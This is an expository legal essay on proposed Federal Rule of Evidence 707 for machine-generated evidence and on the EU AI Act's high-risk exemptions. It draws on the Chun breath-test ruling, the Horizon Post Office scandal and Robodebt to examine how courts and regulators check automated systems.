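On 7 May 2026 the committee replaced the August 2025 text of the proposed rule with a revised version. It agreed that the new version would need a fresh round of publication if it went forward, but chose not to publish it yet because it first wanted technology experts and lawyers in the field to examine the draft in the autumn. Bellin's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, which says the proposed rule "did not survive its public comment period", is therefore accurate for the August 2025 text but misleading about the proposal as a whole.

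The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, the day Bellin's abstract appeared on the blog, so the abstract can't reflect the meeting. Brinsa reports that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, where specialists from OpenAI and Meta were pessimistic about detecting them. LCJ had said the autumn symposium was meant to decide whether both AI drafts were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. On that account, officials have not yet shelved the project, and Rule 707 remains an unadopted draft with poor prospects.

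Proposed Rule 707 could not become law quickly in any case. The committee sent an amendment to Rule 801 for final approval in May 2025. That amendment went through the Supreme Court, reached Congress in April 2026 and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, 19 months after the committee's last vote. Rule 707 would need another comment period before the committee could take such a vote. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away, and suggested that it might become clear during the wait whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

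### Conclusions that no person could state

A breath-testing machine prints a blood alcohol concentration of 0.11 percent. Nobody can perceive a concentration, so it is hard to know what kind of witness the judge should imagine giving that figure. If the witness only smelled the driver's breath, the testimony is worthless and no court would admit it. If she imagines a chemist who measured the alcohol and calculated the figure, the testimony is expert. The second version makes more sense, but it would treat the output of almost any instrument that measures something beyond the human senses as expert testimony, even if nobody doubts the instrument.

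The same problem arises with precise measurements of things that people can perceive. The official notes to Rule 701 include size, weight and distance among the ordinary subjects of lay opinion. A police officer may therefore testify that a bag of powder felt like about half an ounce, but she could not testify from its feel that it weighed 12.4 grams. Taken literally, the test would treat the officer's guess as lay opinion and the laboratory scale's reading as expert testimony, although the scale is far more likely to be right. The August 2025 draft needed its exemption for simple scientific instruments partly because the test alone would not have exempted them.

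A manufacturer could also exploit the test by making its output vaguer. A program might estimate how much a driver has drunk from ten seconds of their voice. If it prints "0.11 percent", only an expert could have said the same. If the manufacturer changes the display to "drunk", the output is something courts routinely let lay witnesses say. The calculation and its errors are the same in both versions, but the second display hides how close the driver was to the program's threshold, which the defence would badly want to know.

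### The face in the photograph

A woman who recognises her brother in a security video can testify that he is the man in it. Identity is another ordinary subject of lay opinion, and her long acquaintance with his face qualifies her to give one. A face recognition program can produce the same identification. If the judge imagines the sister making it, the test is not triggered and the match is admitted without any reliability check.

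The committee clearly doesn't want that result. Its example of the gap is a face recognition match introduced through a witness who only ran the software. For the rule to cover that match, the judge has to imagine someone other than the sister, such as a forensic examiner who compares two photographs of a stranger feature by feature and would be an expert. But the rule refers only to "a witness" and doesn't specify which one.

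In its draft note, the committee describes the trigger differently, as output that "would be treated as expert testimony if coming from a human expert". This would cover face matching, since human experts do that work. It also makes the test nearly circular, because a judge who starts by imagining that the output came from an expert will usually conclude that it is expert testimony.

A better test would be to imagine a person using the machine's *method*. No lay witness recognises a face by searching a database for similar strings of numbers, so Rule 702 would apply. This test also fits the existing distinction between everyday and specialist reasoning, which depends on how a witness reasons, not on what she concludes.

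The method matters because a database search creates a risk that the sister's recognition does not. She compares the man in the video with a few hundred people she knows. If a program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, searching 10 million photographs for one face would still produce about ten false matches, all of people who look unusually like the culprit. A witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well mistake that person for the culprit too.

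Rule 707 does not cover that last danger, however the judge applies the counterfactual, because the rule applies only to evidence that a party offers at trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police found a robbery suspect through a face recognition search, and witnesses then picked him out of photo arrays. An appeals court ordered the prosecution to disclose information about the program so that the defence could challenge its reliability. If the prosecution offers the witnesses' identifications and never mentions the search, the judge has no machine output to test under Rule 707, even though the search put the suspect's photograph in the array. A duty to disclose the search, as in *Arteaga*, would still apply in such a case.

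Imagining a person using the machine's method, instead of just stating its conclusion, also creates a problem. A quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal, and no lay witness tells the time that way, so the judge would again need an exemption for watches.

### A sum that an economist would do

Courts usually hear from an economist when an injured worker claims 20 years of lost earnings. The economist works out the present value, which is the lump sum that would replace the future wages if the worker invested it today. For yearly earnings *A*, a rate of return *r* and *n* years, the formula is

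PV = *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

With earnings of $50,000 a year, the answer is about $744,000 at a 3 percent return and about $623,000 at 5 percent. Choosing the rate takes judgment, and here the choice changes the answer by about $121,000. The rest is arithmetic that any juror with a calculator could check.

If a lawyer types a rate of 3 percent into an online calculator, the result is an instrument reading, because the inputs and an agreed formula determine it. If an AI assistant picks the rate itself, the result is judgment-bearing. The human-counterfactual test covers both, because an economist would normally give either figure.

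A judge could avoid this by imagining a witness who does only what the machine did. Someone who applies a formula to a rate that another witness has already defended is hardly using specialist judgment, and some judges would allow a lay witness to do it. But the judge would have to know which part of the work the machine did, and the figure on the screen is the same whether the machine chose the rate or was given it.

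The redraft instead excludes most such calculators because they don't count as artificial intelligence, so the judge never has to ask whether their output would be expert testimony if a person gave it. That works for a calculator, but it relies on the definition of AI to sort tools that the comparison with a human witness was supposed to sort.

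## Exemptions for simple and familiar tools

A lawyer could give a judge four reasons to exempt a quartz watch from a reliability hearing. The watch is simple, with few working parts and a mechanism a person can follow. It is familiar, because people rely on watches every day. Manufacturers have validated it by testing it against more accurate clocks, and it isn't AI. Since all four reasons apply to a watch, nobody has to decide which one justifies the exemption.

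For other tools, some of the four reasons hold and others don't. The ADE 651, a bomb detector that a British businessman sold to Iraq's security forces, was a swivelling aerial on a plastic handle. It was very simple, contained no AI, and was used by soldiers at checkpoints for years, but it could not detect anything. In 2013 an English court jailed the seller for ten years for fraud. ChatGPT is more familiar to most jurors than a laboratory scale, but it is not simple, and nobody has validated it for most of the questions a court might ask it.

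Only validation gives direct evidence that a tool's outputs are right. Simplicity is indirect evidence, since a tool with few parts has fewer ways to go wrong. Familiarity is evidence only if a tool's users find out when it is wrong and tell each other. A baker with a faulty scale soon gets complaints about the bread, but a soldier whose detector misses a bomb in a passing car may never find out. Knowing that a tool isn't AI rules out only the errors peculiar to AI.

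### From "basic" to "simple" to neither

An early draft of Rule 707 exempted both simple and familiar tools, described as "basic scientific instruments or routinely relied upon commercial software". In papers for the May 2025 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), its reporter, Daniel Capra, warned that the words about software could cover ChatGPT, "if not now, then soon". An exemption based on routine reliance can extend to a product as it becomes popular, even if it becomes no more accurate. The committee dropped the words about software and removed the averaging of figures in a spreadsheet from the examples in its draft note. The note kept the examples of a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer.

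Capra doubted the rule needed even the part about instruments, because courts were unlikely to hold a reliability hearing over a digital thermometer. But he thought lawyers might exploit a rule with no stated limit, and the public would comment more usefully on a draft that had one. The committee therefore published the exemption for "simple scientific instruments".

Furman counts 59 written comments on the August 2025 draft by the deadline, only three of which supported it without reservation. Many commenters called the exemption vague. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) examines each word of the phrase "simple scientific instruments". Psychologists call a questionnaire an instrument, and economists might call a basic statistical model scientific. A graphing calculator is simple compared with a supercomputer but complicated compared with an abacus,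 so today's AI tools might come to count as simple once more powerful ones appear.

The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from the largest American association of plaintiffs' lawyers, argues instead that the clause exempts too little. Courts routinely admit phone location data, electronic health records and data from devices that log truck drivers' hours, and none of these comes from a simple scientific instrument. A truck driver testifying about a crash might have to prove that the logging device works. A mercury thermometer, by contrast, hardly needs an exemption from a rule about machines, because its reading comes from a liquid expanding in a tube.

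The association suggested exempting instruments that people routinely use to produce the same kind of output. This is narrower than the early draft's exemption for popular software, because the tool must be doing its usual job. ChatGPT would qualify for drafting a letter but not, at present, for estimating a worker's lost earnings. If enough accountants began using it for those estimates, it would qualify for that use too, even if no one had checked their accuracy.

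Other commenters wanted to stop sorting machines by type. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, told the committee that a machine's simplicity mattered less than whether someone could reasonably doubt its output. In a May memo that presented this comment to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra conceded that the exemption "got no love" from the public and recommended deleting it. He argued that a simple instrument's output either qualifies for judicial notice or would not be expert testimony if a person gave it, but the second part of that argument fails for the laboratory scale's reading of 12.4 grams.

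### Judicial notice

Judicial notice is a court's acceptance of a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows it when people in the court's area generally know the fact, or when anyone can readily check it in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. A judge could notice that Manhattan is an island because people generally know it, and that 3 March 2025 was a Monday because anyone can check a calendar. The first ground resembles familiarity, while the second is closer to validation. The jury must accept a noticed fact in a civil case but may decline to in a criminal case.

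One advantage of replacing the instruments clause with judicial notice is that judges already know how to apply judicial notice. It also avoids the word "simple", so a complicated system can qualify if its results are beyond dispute. Florida has gone further for online maps. According to the American Association for Justice, a Florida statute has civil courts presume that they should take notice of mapping information, and a party that objects can try to rebut the presumption.

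The text of the May 2026 draft exempts *facts* that a court may judicially notice, while its explanatory note exempts AI whose *reliability* a court may judicially notice. Suppose a party offers a map app's prediction that a drive would take 42 minutes to show that the defendant could not have reached the scene in time. The text gives no exemption, because traffic varies and the prediction is therefore open to dispute. Under the note, a judge who regards the app as generally reliable could exempt the prediction anyway. The text is safer here, because a generally reliable app can still be wrong about a particular drive.

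Furman reports that at the May meeting, the Department of Justice called judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Andrea Roth expected courts to settle on which technologies qualify after a transition period. That seems plausible for widely used tools, since one judge can follow another's reasoning. But if a judge takes judicial notice of a product's reliability in 2027 and its maker releases a new version in 2028, the judge will not have considered that version.

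### What parties actually dispute

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), which allows evidence to be authenticated by showing that a process or system produces an accurate result, is the closest current law comes to a general accuracy check on machines. In 2025 Capra advised against abolishing it, partly because courts might need it for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* tested this possible need by collecting the federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and 1 April 2026.

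The search produced 19 opinions, 12 of them in civil cases. Nearly all concerned fairly complex electronic devices, such as phones, computers and GPS units. None concerned a scale or a blood pressure monitor. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19, and in most of the others the judge or the opposing party had brought it up.

Nineteen opinions are a small sample, and they leave out evidence that nobody contested, so the study can't show how often courts admit readings from simple machines. It is better evidence of what parties dispute. An exemption for simple instruments would have spared these parties very little litigation, because the devices they argued about were familiar but not simple.

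One of the 19 cases involved an Apple AirTag, a coin-sized tracker that the government used to follow missing mail. The witness who testified about it did not know how it worked internally. Capra thought the August 2025 version of Rule 707 would have applied to this evidence. The May 2026 version probably would not, because an AirTag probably isn't AI. The essay therefore recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now. Otherwise, a party could offer data from a complicated device that uses no AI, through a witness who doesn't understand it, without any check on reliability.

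### Which programs count as AI?

The committee had already rejected "machine learning" twice and "computer-generated" once as the rule's subject. When it turned to "artificial intelligence", Capra found the common definition, software that does what people previously thought required human cognition, "pretty content-free". The definition is also broad enough to cover a pocket calculator, which does long division that once took a clerk.

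The committee instead chose the definition in the 2020 statute, and its draft note adds a passage in which Congress says that AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and *infers* from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

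Consider a lender that could use any of three programs to decide on loans. One is a decision table written by a manager, with a row that refuses anyone who has missed three or more payments in the past year and earns less than $50,000. Another is a linear regression, which a computer fits to the records of 10,000 past loans by finding the coefficients that best predict the losses. Suppose it arrives at

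expected loss = 900 + 400*m* − 10*y*

where *m* is the number of missed payments, *y* is yearly income in thousands of dollars, and the loss is in dollars. For an applicant with three missed payments and an income of $40,000, the expected loss is $1,700. The lender refuses anyone above $1,500. The last program is a neural network, which learns from the same records by adjusting many thousands of numerical weights. All three refuse this applicant.

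| Program | US statutory definition | EU definition and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Decision table | Covered on its wording, but probably not if read with Congress's description | Not covered |
| Linear regression | Covered | Disputable |
| Neural network | Covered | Covered |

The American definition covers any machine-based system that can make decisions for a purpose set by people, which on its face includes the table. Congress's description suggests otherwise, because no automated analysis produced the table's rows. Under the draft note, judges should consider that description, so the outcome would depend on how much weight a judge gave it.

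The doubt about regression in Europe comes from guidelines on the definition that the European Commission issued in February 2025. They are not binding, and they leave out four kinds of software:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database;
- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb such as those in older chess programs;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

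In their discussion of optimisation, the guidelines say that linear and logistic regression can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. The lender could cite that passage. A regulator could answer that the lender is scoring people for credit, not speeding up an optimisation. The regulator's reading seems better, since credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the lender could otherwise avoid the duties by choosing an older statistical method and refusing much the same people.

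The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. But lenders have used regression for decades, and that long use is weak evidence that any one lender's coefficients are fair or accurate.

People can also hide the difference between the programs. The lender's staff could compute the regression's answer for every combination of missed payments and income band and print the results as a table. The exclusion for rules written entirely by people should not apply to this table, because its rows would come from the loan data and not from a manager's judgment. An inspector who saw only the printed table could not tell where the rows came from.

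### Breath-alcohol devices

Roth warned the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that judges might read "artificial intelligence" to exclude basic software, such as the programs that calculate blood alcohol. The committee recorded her concern in the May 2026 memo. Courts have long examined the reliability of such software when an expert relies on it.

Almost every driver knows what a breath-testing machine is for, but the machines are complex inside. The Alcotest 7110, used in New Jersey, measures alcohol with both infrared light and an electrochemical cell, and software turns the measurements into a reported result. In *State v. Chun* (2008), drivers charged with drunk driving asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to find the machine unreliable. The court had a retired judge hear the scientific evidence, then sent the case back to him so that experts could examine the source code. One firm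 examined it for the defendants and another for the manufacturer, Draeger.

The defence's experts criticised much of the programming as below industry standards, but the court concluded that most of these criticisms did not affect the results. But the reviewers also found a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. An ordinary test used two breath samples, and the operator took a third if the two disagreed too much. In three-sample tests, the fault could make the machine report a wrong final figure. The court ordered a correction and more frequent calibration, and held the machine reliable enough for general use subject to its conditions.

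An exemption for familiar tools would have left this fault undetected. Drivers and police officers had no way to notice it, because the printout showed an ordinary-looking number. The review took a long time and found one error that affected only a minority of tests, but it still seems worthwhile because prosecutors did not have to repeat it. After *Chun*, they could prove a result with documents about the particular machine's calibration and its operator's training. One examination of the software served for many thousands of later cases, at least until the software changed.

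The calibration documents mattered as much as the code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court considered more than 20,000 breath tests after prosecutors accused a state police sergeant of skipping a calibration step that required him to check the temperature of a test solution with a certified digital thermometer. The court held that breath results from machines calibrated without the check were inadmissible. A digital thermometer was one of the committee's three examples of a simple scientific instrument, and nobody suggested that this one was faulty.

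### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's sales and payments and worked out how much cash should be in the till. If the sub-postmaster who ran the branch counted less, the Post Office demanded the shortfall and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that used Horizon data.

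Calculating a shortfall takes only addition and subtraction, so the figure is an instrument reading. Neither the American nor the European definition of AI would cover Horizon, the software that produced it. But the records Horizon used could still be wrong. In one fault that came to light in 2015, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. Each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon counted it four times, as £32,000, overstating the cash the branch should have held by £24,000.

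In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults had caused false shortfalls. Appeal courts began to quash the convictions, and in 2024 Parliament and the Scottish Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

Familiarity should have worked better as a safeguard here than it did with the breath tests. Thousands of sub-postmasters used Horizon every day, in effect testing it, and many noticed that its figures were wrong. But many who rang the helpline were told that no one else had the problem. The Post Office, which received their complaints, was also prosecuting some of them.

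A change in English law made the errors harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section because it was burdensome and did little good. It quoted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from mistakes in the data entered. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

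Courts then returned to an older presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly when it was used, unless there was evidence otherwise. The traditional examples were stopwatches, speedometers and traffic lights, and a leading textbook limited the presumption to kinds of instrument that are commonly known to work more often than not. In *Castle v. Cross* (1984), the High Court applied it to a breath-testing machine. Extending it to an accounting network used in thousands of branches was a much larger step. A driver can compare a speedometer with another car's, but a sub-postmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption needed error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

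The presumption was only part of what went wrong. The Post Office failed to disclose faults that it knew about, and many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Section 69 might not have protected the defendants who went to trial. In *R v. Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills could satisfy the section by testifying that they worked. The Post Office could probably have found a similar witness for Horizon.

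A group of lawyers and computing specialists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a different approach after the High Court's judgment. The party relying on a computer would first disclose documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as its list of known errors, records of software changes and security audits. If these were missing or showed a problem, the party would have to prove that the evidence was unaffected. Horizon's list of known errors alone would have given defendants material for challenging the evidence. For a sound system, disclosure should take little effort because the documents already exist.

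In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The call closed on 15 April 2025 with the presumption still in force. The ministry wanted a reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not ordinary digital material such as text messages and social media posts. It still has to define the difference, which is hard for evidence such as a shortfall shown by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, because the sub-postmaster typed in most of the figures and the software stored them and added them up.

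## How much the system is left to decide

Horizon had almost nothing to decide, while the AI assistant that totals a firm's suspicious payments must first decide which payments are suspicious. A rule that required close examination only of systems with discretion would cover the assistant but not Horizon.

The idea of discretion, or room to choose, comes from legal thinking about officials, and it needs some adjusting before it fits software.

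### Discretion in people

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, since it exists only as a space inside a ring of limits. One of his examples is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol. Experience has no fixed measure, so the sergeant has to use judgment, but he can still choose the wrong men. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. He also applied that term to an official whose ruling nobody can overturn, such as an umpire, even though the umpire is bound by the rules of the game. A sergeant told to take any five men has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing them. He can choose foolishly, but any five men would satisfy the order.

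A hiring program that has to find the strongest applicants has weak discretion, because some answers are better than others and people can dispute its choices. A chatbot that has to write a limerick on any subject has strong discretion but can do very little harm with it. An oversight trigger based only on how much discretion a system has would therefore cover far too many systems. The EU's AI Act avoids this by making discretion relevant only within its list of high-risk uses.

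American public law makes a simpler distinction between ministerial and discretionary acts. In Mississippi v. Johnson (1867), the Supreme Court described a ministerial duty as a simple, definite one that leaves nothing to discretion. If a clerk must issue a fishing licence to anyone who fills in the form and pays the fee, a court can order her to issue it. If a statute lets her license any "suitable" person, a court can order her to decide but will not normally tell her what to decide.

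Judges use this contrast to decide when not to intervene, so an official with more discretion usually faces less interference. AI regulators do the opposite and examine a system more closely the more it has to decide. Legislators give an official discretion because they trust her judgment, and her superiors can dismiss her if she abuses it. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust an untested hiring program, so the closer scrutiny makes sense.

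### Weights and thresholds that somebody has already fixed

A developer might object that her program never has any discretion. Once trained, a typical scoring model multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so the same CV gets the same score every time. On this view, every program is like the clerk with the fishing licences.

But predictability doesn't remove discretion in Dworkin's sense, which depends on what the order leaves open. If a sergeant is ordered to take his five most experienced men and always picks the five oldest, his choice is predictable, but the order still left him to decide what counts as experience. Similarly, an employer who asks for "suitable" applicants hasn't said how much a two-year career gap should count against someone, so the program's scoring determines that, even if the scoring is mechanical.

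It is harder to say who made the choice. If a manager writes a points table that deducts five points for a career gap, the manager has exercised the discretion once for every future applicant. If a model learns from past hiring records, the developer chooses the records and the outcome to predict, and training then sets the weight on a career gap. Other weights were possible, but no person can give a reason for this one, and perhaps nobody ever looks at it.

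Thresholds raise a similar problem. Suppose a program scores 200 applicants and the employer interviews everyone above 70, which is 30 people. At a threshold of 60, it would interview 55. Whether the 25 people in between get an interview depends on a number that somebody typed into a settings menu. An inspector who examined only how the software produces its output would find a comparison between two numbers, which is about as ministerial as an act can be.

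English judges faced this problem with human officials in British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology (1971). The British government gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to keep its threshold as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that rejects everything under £25 leaves no way for a new argument to change the result. Where a statute calls for an official to consider each case, removing that discretion may itself be unlawful.

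### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) of the AI Act is the most important legal rule that uses discretion as a trigger. It exempts a system whose purpose is on the high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (European Commission's published text). A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. None mentions discretion, but all describe work that leaves a system little to decide about a person's case.

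The Act required guidelines on this rule by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and comments were due by 23 June, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the Commission was expected to discuss the draft with the AI Board, where the member states sit, and take another round of comments before adoption. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final version would not bind courts, but national authorities would probably follow it.

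A *narrow procedural task* changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. One of the draft's examples is a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Another is a system that scans visa files, turns them into searchable text, puts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The visa system would lose its exemption if it labelled a document "useful" or "less useful", hid one, or suggested how credible the applicant was. Scoring and ranking don't qualify as procedural either. Sending incomplete forms back to applicants can, presumably because checking whether a field is empty takes no judgment.

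A system may also *improve the result of a completed human activity*. The European Commission emphasizes the choice of "improve" over "review". Software can flag contradictions in a finished report or link the report's conclusions to the evidence, but it can't offer a substantially different answer, and the changes must not affect anyone's rights or economic position. This limit may be hard to apply in practice, because if software flags a contradiction in a benefits decision and the official corrects it, the claimant may well receive a different payment.

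Under the condition on *decision patterns*, a system may compare finished human decisions with earlier ones, for example to find a teacher whose grades have drifted. This allows software a larger role than the other three conditions do, because its findings can lead someone to change a decision. A person therefore has to reconsider the case by looking again at the original material as well as the discrepancy. The system must not work out criteria from the old decisions and propose a new answer.

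The last condition covers a *preparatory task*, which is done before the assessment begins and typically involves indexing, searching or linking files. A system could find the relevant statutes and internal guidance for an official deciding a benefits claim. It could not recommend an outcome or evaluate the claim, because the European Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role.

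Two employment examples in the same draft come closest to testing discretion alone. If a recruiter supplies the duties and required qualifications, a system that writes them up as a job description is exempt. If the system works out the qualifications from a general description of the job, it is high-risk. The two job descriptions might be identical, but in the second case the software determined who would be eligible. A system may also remind a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire, provided it does so "free from discretionary consideration" and suggests no decision.

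The conditions are meant to identify systems without material influence on decisions, so the European Commission interprets all four narrowly. It also treats them as exhaustive. A maker whose system meets one condition need not separately prove that the system is safe, and proving safety does not exempt a system that meets none. According to Data Protection Report, the draft leaves no general exemption for harmless systems. Some harmless ranking tools will therefore face the full duties. This drawback is probably acceptable, because the maker makes the first classification, and an outsider can check whether a tool ranks people more easily than whether its maker was right to call the ranking harmless.

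### Profiling, linked systems and human reviewers

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even when it meets one of the four conditions. Under the Act's definition, which comes from data protection law, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Neither is predicting which shipping containers break import rules, since that evaluates goods.

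One of the draft's examples is a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern. It could qualify for the exemption under the condition on decision patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the rule protects recruiters as well as applicants.

The override makes up for a weakness in the test of discretion. A two-line formula that predicts from someone's postcode whether they will turn up for work has no discretion, but it still evaluates a person, and may do so very unfairly. If Article 6(3) depended only on how much the software had to decide, it would exempt such a formula.

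Makers could also try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work. Suppose one AI agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job advertisement, and a third drafts invitations to the best matches. The extracting agent might be exempt on its own, but the European Commission would judge the three as one system because their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, so the extracting agent would lose its exemption. A procedural component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed or structure the outputs that influence individual cases.

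The draft is unclear about agents. In one passage, linked agents count as a single high-risk system when together they serve a high-risk purpose. Another passage, read literally, denies the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic one. An agent that only sends "we have received your application" emails would then lose the exemption, although the draft elsewhere treats it as exempt. The first reading seems better, since an acknowledgement email doesn't become dangerous just because another agent triggered it.

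Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's class. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's intended purpose, and a tool for ranking job applicants has the same purpose even if a recruiter approves the list. In Dworkin's terms, the tool loses the final say but still judges who is suitable. Human involvement can still help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that a person had finished the work before the software improved it.

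### One CV tool in four versions

Suppose a software company sells a tool for handling job applications and expands it over several years. The draft guidelines would probably classify its versions as follows.

| Version | What the tool has to settle | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs into a standard file | Which words are a name, a date or a degree | Exempt |
| Sorts them by job | Which vacancy the applicant named | Exempt |
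| Highlights passages | Which parts of a CV deserve attention | High-risk |
| Ranks candidates | Who is better than whom | High-risk |

The converter resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a system that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. The slip doesn't affect the result, because meeting one condition is enough.

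Sorting applications by job is like sorting school applications by grade, as long as the applicants have said which job they want. But if a warehouse firm invites general applications and the tool decides who would suit the office and who would suit the loading bay, it is assessing how well each person fits a role. The draft treats such matching as high-risk, so the second tool may be high-risk even if it has the same label as the first.

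The draft has no example of highlighting, but its treatment of "useful" and "less useful" labels suggests how to classify it. A tool that highlights every appearance of a phrase the recruiter has typed, such as "forklift licence", is only searching and is probably exempt. If the tool instead highlights an applicant's strongest passages, it has to decide what counts as strong. Highlighting a passage then has the same effect as labelling it "useful", and a recruiter with 300 CVs may read little else. The tool probably also profiles the applicant, because it evaluates evidence of how well that person would work.

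Tools that rank job candidates are easy to classify. The European Commission lists ranked shortlists as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the ranking is a main input to the decision. Adding an approval button in a later version would not change that classification.

Other recruitment examples fit the idea of discretion less well. An agency's search tool is high-risk even though recruiters set the criteria, such as years of experience, and the tool only finds the people who match. A system that measures whether pilots' eyesight and reactions meet the required thresholds is also high-risk, though its measurements look much like instrument readings. But a system that checks lawyers' bar membership against an official register is exempt, even though an "unconfirmed" result could lead to an applicant's rejection. The register check answers one factual question and refers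 any problem to a person. The search tool and the pilot test leave little to the software's discretion, but their results decide who goes forward, so the Commission considers a system's effect as well as its discretion.

Freshfields notes that the company can't avoid all this by forbidding ranking in its terms of service if its marketing or technical documents suggest a wider purpose. An employer that skips the tool and has a general-purpose chatbot sift the CVs isn't safe either. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that puts a general tool to a high-risk use can take on a maker's duties, which are much heavier than an ordinary user's.

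### What the maker has to disclose

Under the draft, a maker writes an assessment before relying on Article 6(3), explaining the system's purpose, why its use is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. National authorities can reclassify the system and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the duties.

The maker must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this duty, calling registration crucial for public accountability, but deleted two items from the earlier list of required information, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex II*. These were a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk and the list of countries where the maker had put the system on the market.

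The entry still names the condition the maker relies on. A job applicant could therefore learn that the maker of a highlighting tool claims it performs a "preparatory task", but not why the maker thinks so, and would have to hope that an authority asks to see the assessment. Deleting the summary spares the maker little work, since it has to write the full explanation anyway. Because the rule depends so heavily on makers classifying their own systems, the deletion seems to do more harm than good.

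The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. If the company releases its ranking version in November 2027, it can keep selling that version unchanged, but if it waits until 2028 to add ranking to the file converter, it faces the full duties. The exemption is narrower for older systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

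### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the strongest evidence against using discretion as the only trigger for oversight. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits each fortnight based on what a person had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. When people did not explain a difference to the agency's satisfaction, the scheme spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and demanded back any benefit that the averaged income seemed to rule out.

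Take a casual worker who earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, earns nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she has no work. She has claimed correctly. Her yearly income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If, to simplify the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the formula finds an overpayment of

(500 − 150) × 0.5 = $175 a fortnight

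Over the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, that makes a debt of $2,275, none of which she owes. If she had earned $500 every fortnight, that debt would have been correct. The formula worked for people with steady pay but failed for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid roughly $751 million. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism". It found that the scheme had saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of some $565 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink told them they owed money.

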